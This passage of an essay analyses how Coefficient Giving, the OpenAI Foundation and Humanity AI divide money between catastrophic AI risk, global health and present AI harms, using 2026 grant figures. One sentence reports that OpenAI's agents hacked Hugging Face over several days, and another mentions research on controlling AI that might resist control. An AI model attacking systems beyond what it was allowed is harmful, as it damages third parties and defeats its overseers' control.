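The other members of Open Philanthropy's board, including Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger, agreed the allocation mattered but generally did not share the signalling rationale. Karnofsky thought they would accept a different reason, which was that many of the organisation's causes were so ambitious that the members would worry more about deceiving themselves if it gave nothing substantial to simple, evidence-backed charity.

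To a critic, the funder seems to be describing step 4 in its own words: it funds work on present suffering because doing so earns trust for its other work. Karnofsky also wrote in 2016 that familiar causes help journalists and other casual observers understand the organisation's motives, and that this could benefit its "brand and credibility". Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes a harsher accusation about the wider movement. It uses Gleiberman's research to argue that leaders used causes such as poverty to attract donors and recruits who would have found talk of AI risk confusing.

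In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) finds a similar pattern in how people tell the movement's history. The usual account begins with Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty. Crary points out that Yudkowsky, who was already writing about intelligent machines, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave the movement its name.

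Defenders can reply that a signal of good values can be sincere. A person who visits a sick friend may hope the friend notices and still care about the friend. Karnofsky published the signalling rationale himself, so he probably didn't mean to hide it. The allocation also did not depend on that motive, because the colleagues who rejected it still wanted the money to go to the charities. They saw the money as protection against their own mistakes, not as publicity.

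The defence is weaker on whether the signal was costly. In the example, a funder that gives $100 million of its $1 billion to present harms seems to give up a tenth of its research. But if the resulting trust made the other $900 million about 11% more effective, for instance by attracting better researchers, the research would achieve as much as before. A funder who cared only about the far future could then make the same allocation without setting back its research. Outsiders could still infer that the funder valued its reputation, but not whether it valued anything else.

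Karnofsky also wanted an amount that felt "significant". He considered less than 1% clearly too little, and more than half clearly too much if other opportunities seemed likely to do far more good. This is a sensible way to choose the size of a signal, but it depends little on how much the recipients need.

Open Philanthropy's money for GiveWell's charities, which mainly help poor people abroad with health, is good evidence that it cared about people alive today. The money is much weaker evidence for a promise to address both present and catastrophic AI harms, because a funder can help prevent malaria for decades without ever helping someone harmed by an algorithm.

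### Who sets the shares, and for how long

In the 2018 plan, interested staff would each propose an allocation, write down how plausible they found each worldview, and discuss their disagreements. Karnofsky suggested they might enter their views in a spreadsheet showing the median share for each worldview. The results would be only advisory, and Tuna and Moskovitz, who funded the work through their foundation, Good Ventures, would make the final decision.

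That is normal in private philanthropy, where donors decide how to use their own money, but it makes the arrangement less like an agreement between people with different values. Staff may represent the interests of poor people, animals or future generations, but none of these groups can object if the donors reduce their share. People harmed by AI have no bucket of their own, so they don't even have a representative.

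Coefficient Giving says in *Worldview diversification* that it "might choose differently" if one worldview came to dominate. It is honest about this condition, but the condition means that separate budgets protect present causes only while the funder doubts the argument against them. If staff became convinced that R was 50,000 on a scale that every worldview should accept, present causes could lose their funding.

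The reasons for diversifying conflict on whether a funder would break a commitment by ending work on present harms after a change of view. A funder that supports several causes to keep its options open must be free to withdraw from some of them later. Coefficient Giving lists the ability to redirect resources quickly as one of the policy's benefits. On that reasoning, ending the work would be a proper use of the option.

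The agreement behind the veil of ignorance supports the opposite conclusion. It is meant to bind whoever turns out to be rich, including someone certain that their own cause matters most. A funder that relied on the agreement while it was uncertain, then abandoned it once it was convinced of longtermism, would be like the heir who refuses to share after the draw.

*Worldview diversification* bases Coefficient Giving's case mainly on the claim that worldviews may have no common scale, along with diminishing returns and practical benefits, and not on that agreement. The share of funding each worldview gets is therefore better described as a policy than as a promise. The 2018 update gave grantees some protection by favouring stable budgets, respect for implicit commitments, and gradual cuts over several years. An organisation that lost its place in the portfolio would probably have time to look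 for other donors, but it would have no claim to the money after that.

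## What funders' spending shows about their commitments

According to Smith, Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. The larger budget in the invented example happens to be the same amount, which makes it easy to compare the example with actual giving.

Suppose a funder with $2 billion scored everything on one scale and put R at 50,000. It would leave at most about $40,000 for people who need help now, even on the curve where returns fall fastest. A funder that divides its money among worldviews would give each a substantial share. A funder that helped people today only for its reputation would look for the cheapest gifts that people notice and aim them at its critics' main complaint. This last prediction is the vaguest, because a very rich funder might consider $50 million a small price for goodwill.

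A funder could also compare causes by how much good they do for people alive today. Such a funder might spend heavily on both AI safety and malaria and still give nothing to the victims of a biased algorithm.

### Coefficient Giving's grants up to late 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Its biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first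 part of 2026.

Its spending on global health rose just as abruptly. In December 2025 the board set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and seven months later it raised this to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The new sum nearly doubles the total it had committed to those recommendations over the previous decade. Recent grants pay for teams that vaccinate children in remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for adding iron to wheat flour in India.

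The sums for AI safety and for global health are roughly equal. If returns to the two causes diminish at the same rate, a one-scale funder would divide its money equally only if R were about 1. With an R of 50,000, it would not give a billion dollars to vaccines and bed nets under any of the curves considered earlier.

A critic could answer, with some justification, that the organisation ran out of ways to spend on AI. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its AI work, whereas GiveWell can absorb a great deal of money with little extra administration. But Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down many AI and biosecurity proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. A strict longtermist could also save leftover money for later AI work, which Cotra thought would look better than spending it on people alive today. Saving is less attractive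 to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, because the money might come too late.

### Why the health money arrived in 2026

Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a "one-off surge". It is spending the money now mainly because it expects much more funding for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. If each extra dollar in a year does less good than the last, it is better to spend evenly than to spend little now and a great deal later. On the diminishing-returns curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's opportunities, $1 billion in each of two years does about a tenth more good than $200 million followed by $1.8 billion. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use larger sums.

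AI is a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to spend their global health money sooner. They generally expect that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world far richer and so reduce the need for aid, which means the money would do more good if they spent it soon. This is almost the reverse of what critics predict, since a belief in powerful AI leads the funders to help poor people sooner. But the argument is about when to spend what the announcement calls "a fixed pot" of money for global health and wellbeing, and it gives no reason to make the pot larger.

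The organisation also says that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. Diversification across worldviews plays only a small part in its explanation, though it is the reason that matters most to the portfolio defence. Berger sees GiveWell's grants as a "modestly valuable" addition to that diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for any advantage the grants have.

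In 2026 Coefficient Giving halved its bar for such grants to 1,000, so each dollar must now do as much good as $1,000 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To meet the new bar, health work must add a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. GiveWell lowered its threshold the same year and estimates that this may allow about $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made. Like the earlier changes to the bar, these changes affect how money is divided within global health, not between global health and AI.

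One year of high spending cannot show that the budget will stay large. Until July 2026, Coefficient Giving planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in a year when AI safety funding was on course to exceed $1 billion. In its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the expected new money depends on three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to global health and wellbeing. The organisation thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero. A portfolio funder would presumably protect the health budget if the new money did not arrive, so spending in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence than one year of high spending.

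The surge is harder to explain as an attempt to buy goodwill. Coefficient Giving already had a $175 million commitment, and another $825 million is an expensive way to improve on it. Reputation may still have played some part, because the organisation now wants to advise many donors and a large, well-documented health programme could help attract them. Coefficient Giving says that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million. But flour fortification is unlikely to satisfy people who accuse AI funders of ignoring algorithmic discrimination, so it would be a poor choice for a funder who mainly wanted to please them.

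### Commitments and payments

Most of these figures are commitments, which can take years to reach anyone. GiveWell reports in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and more than $400 million in roughly the first half of 2026. It expected its 2026 grants, funded by all its donors, to approach or exceed $1 billion. Some of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion may therefore reach health programmes after 2026.

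The AI grants also cover more than one year. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. These longer periods may explain why the sums announced for AI safety, biosecurity and GiveWell total more than $2.15 billion, which exceeds Smith's $2 billion estimate for all of Coefficient Giving's work in 2026. Any share calculated from these announcements is therefore approximate.

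The difference is much greater at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in assets, nearly all of them shares in the company or rights to shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States, but it awarded only about $41 million in grants that year, according to the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By early December 2026 it had committed $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

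### What Coefficient Giving spends on present AI harms

Money for vaccines and bed nets does not help people harmed by AI, so critics have to judge the promise to fund work on both present and catastrophic AI harms by what Coefficient Giving spends on present harms.

The funder's main AI budget is for catastrophic risk. Its call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, is for work that helps mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds has a similar focus. Work on hiring discrimination or police surveillance could qualify only if it also made a catastrophe less likely.

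The clearest exception is Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals*, which has $10–30 million to allocate to work on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. In it, the organisation admits that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth has not focused on the possibility that AI will transform the world. It wants the new projects to address outcomes that fall short of catastrophe but still differ sharply from the past, especially for poor people.

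Some of the suggested projects concern harms that may already have begun. One would measure every quarter how AI affects pay, hours and employment in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation in poorer countries. Another would help regulators there oversee automated hiring, gig platforms and financial services that use AI. Others concern possible future problems, such as how a government could pay for health care if AI shrank the wages it taxes. Several are meant to spread AI's benefits, for example by preparing clinical trials for drugs that AI discovers. These projects are illustrations rather than grants. Only part of the $10–30 million is likely to go to present AI harms.

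Even the whole $10–30 million would be only 1–3% of the $1 billion for AI safety. Under Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns, a funder that split its money in those proportions would be acting as if R were somewhere between 12 and 25. That is far below 50,000, but it is weak evidence of what the organisation believes, because the $10–30 million comes from the health and wellbeing side, where applicants compete with malaria nets rather than AI safety research.

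The call is also between 0.5% and 1.5% of the $2 billion total. Karnofsky once considered less than 1% for straightforward charity clearly too little to feel significant. By that standard, the call is about the smallest that could count. Its size fits the prediction about reputation, but its subject hardly does, since few of the organisation's critics have demanded research on tax systems in poorer countries.

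The boundary between present and catastrophic harms is not always clear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, over several days. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood because of what more powerful systems might do, but in this case Redwood's work helped explain an attack that had already happened. Safety money can address present harms in which a system escapes control, but it is much less likely to help someone with an unfair credit score.

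### What other funders give

The OpenAI Foundation has made a larger commitment to the effects of AI on work. In March 2026 it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, community programmes, and AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the problems AI brings. Siddarth and Zaremba explain in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that an initial $250 million is for "secure and abundant economic futures", through grants, partnerships and the foundation's own work. Constantin reports in *RAISE US* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are also backing a $500 million effort to retrain American workers.

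Some of the foundation's domestic giving isn't meant for people AI harms. Its People-First AI Fund awarded $50 million to local groups in its first round, and in October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the recipients provide community services, arts or local journalism, and the grants let them explore how AI could strengthen their work. They don't have to use AI. A local newspaper could spend its grant on investigating a welfare algorithm, but that is not the fund's purpose.

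The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation. Its wealth consists of a stake in the company, and the programme's $250 million cost is about 0.15% of that stake. If the programme made the public and politicians friendlier to OpenAI and so raised its value by 0.15%, the foundation would recover the cost. This interest doesn't show what motivated the foundation, but it means Crary's worry about reputation laundering applies more directly here than to a grantmaker that pays for safety research.

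Foundations with no special commitment to catastrophic risk have made the broadest pledge. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation lists democracy, education, culture, labour and security as the initiative's priorities, and mentions automated credit decisions and the theft of artists' work. The foundation says the first $18 million in grants supports public education about AI, research and journalism on accountability, and community groups that want a say in AI standards. The partners also make their own grants, so they have spent more than $18 million in total.

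| Funder | Largest relevant commitments | Closest to work on present AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026; $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations | Part of a $10–30 million call |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year for disease, jobs, AI resilience and communities | Initial $250 million for AI's economic effects |
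| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Much of the $500 million |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Whether that is too little depends on R. If these were the only two sources of money and R were 4, then under Karnofsky's guess work on present harms should receive 12% of the combined $1.1 billion, or $133 million, which is $33 million more than Humanity AI's pledge provides. If the OpenAI Foundation also spent its $250 million in a single year, all on present harms, that work would have far more than its share and the next dollar should go to safety research. Governments, companies and universities also pay for both kinds of work, so this calculation doesn't establish which is underfunded, but it shows that a funder with a modest R could reach either conclusion.

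### A year of healthy life for $100

Coefficient Giving's bar for health and wellbeing grants could explain its small spending on present AI harms, even if it didn't count future people at all. The small spending therefore doesn't show that Coefficient Giving passed over these harms because of the astronomical number of possible future people.

In the invented example, work on present harms saves a life for $5,000. If each person saved lives another 50 healthy years, the work costs $100 per healthy year and would just meet the bar. But that example was deliberately generous. A legal charity might instead spend $5,000 to win back $20,000 for a family that earns $25,000 a year. If money is worth twice as much to that family as to someone on $50,000, each dollar spent does as much good as giving $8 to the better-off person, while the bar is $1,000.

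A campaign could do much better than an individual case. If $1 million persuaded a government to repay $5,000 to each of 120,000 such families, every dollar would do as much good as $1,200, which is above the bar. This estimate leaves out the cost to taxpayers and assumes that the government would not otherwise have repaid the money. If the campaign had only a one-in-ten chance of success, the figure would fall to $120.

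In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving says it assesses grants by their expected effect on health and economic prosperity. This measure counts the income and health a family loses because of a false accusation, but not the fact that a public authority wronged them.

AI safety research might pass the same test. In the example, $1 billion saves 800,000 people alive today in expectation. If each would otherwise lose 40 years, the research costs about $31 per year of life. With Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate of how much the money reduces the risk, the research costs about $312 per year of life and fails the test. A funder who cared only about present people, but was fairly optimistic about safety research, could therefore produce a budget much like Coefficient Giving's, with large sums for safety and malaria and very little for algorithmic discrimination.

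Coefficient Giving's budget doesn't show whether its staff use longtermist expected-value reasoning. In his interview with Smith, Berger recalled the original case for working on AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That is expected-value reasoning, but it needn't be longtermist, because a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be a very big outcome even without counting future generations. The spending is consistent with concern for present people, concern for all future people, or both, funded from separate budgets.

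The explanation may make little difference to someone harmed by an algorithm. If a funder promised to support work on both kinds of AI harm but set a funding bar that almost no work on present harms could meet, its own method would prevent it from keeping that promise, and longtermism would not be the cause. The complaint is weaker against a funder that says openly that its AI programme is for catastrophic risk, as Coefficient Giving does.

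### Public concern and the division of money

Researchers have also tested the more common complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) conclude that it does not. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Concern about current problems stayed high even after participants read dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

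In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as a series of premises and find it largely unsupported. They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

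Present harms may arouse more public concern than catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when the messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A funder worried about extinction might therefore pay for campaigns about lost jobs to build support for regulating AI. Those campaigns would draw attention to present harms without necessarily funding any help for the people who suffer them.

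Critics of a foundation can learn little about its budget from these findings. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but money a foundation spends on one problem is unavailable for the other. Berger acknowledges in his letter that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Its grantmakers also have limited time, so a month spent investigating an alignment laboratory leaves less time to look for a good legal charity.

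Fear of catastrophe could still increase total funding by drawing in new donors, and Coefficient Giving's budgets for AI safety and global health both grew in 2026. But a larger total does not guarantee more money for every cause. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety were on course to rise by about $650 million in one year, more than twenty times the maximum it planned to spend on its entire funding call on AI and global wellbeing.
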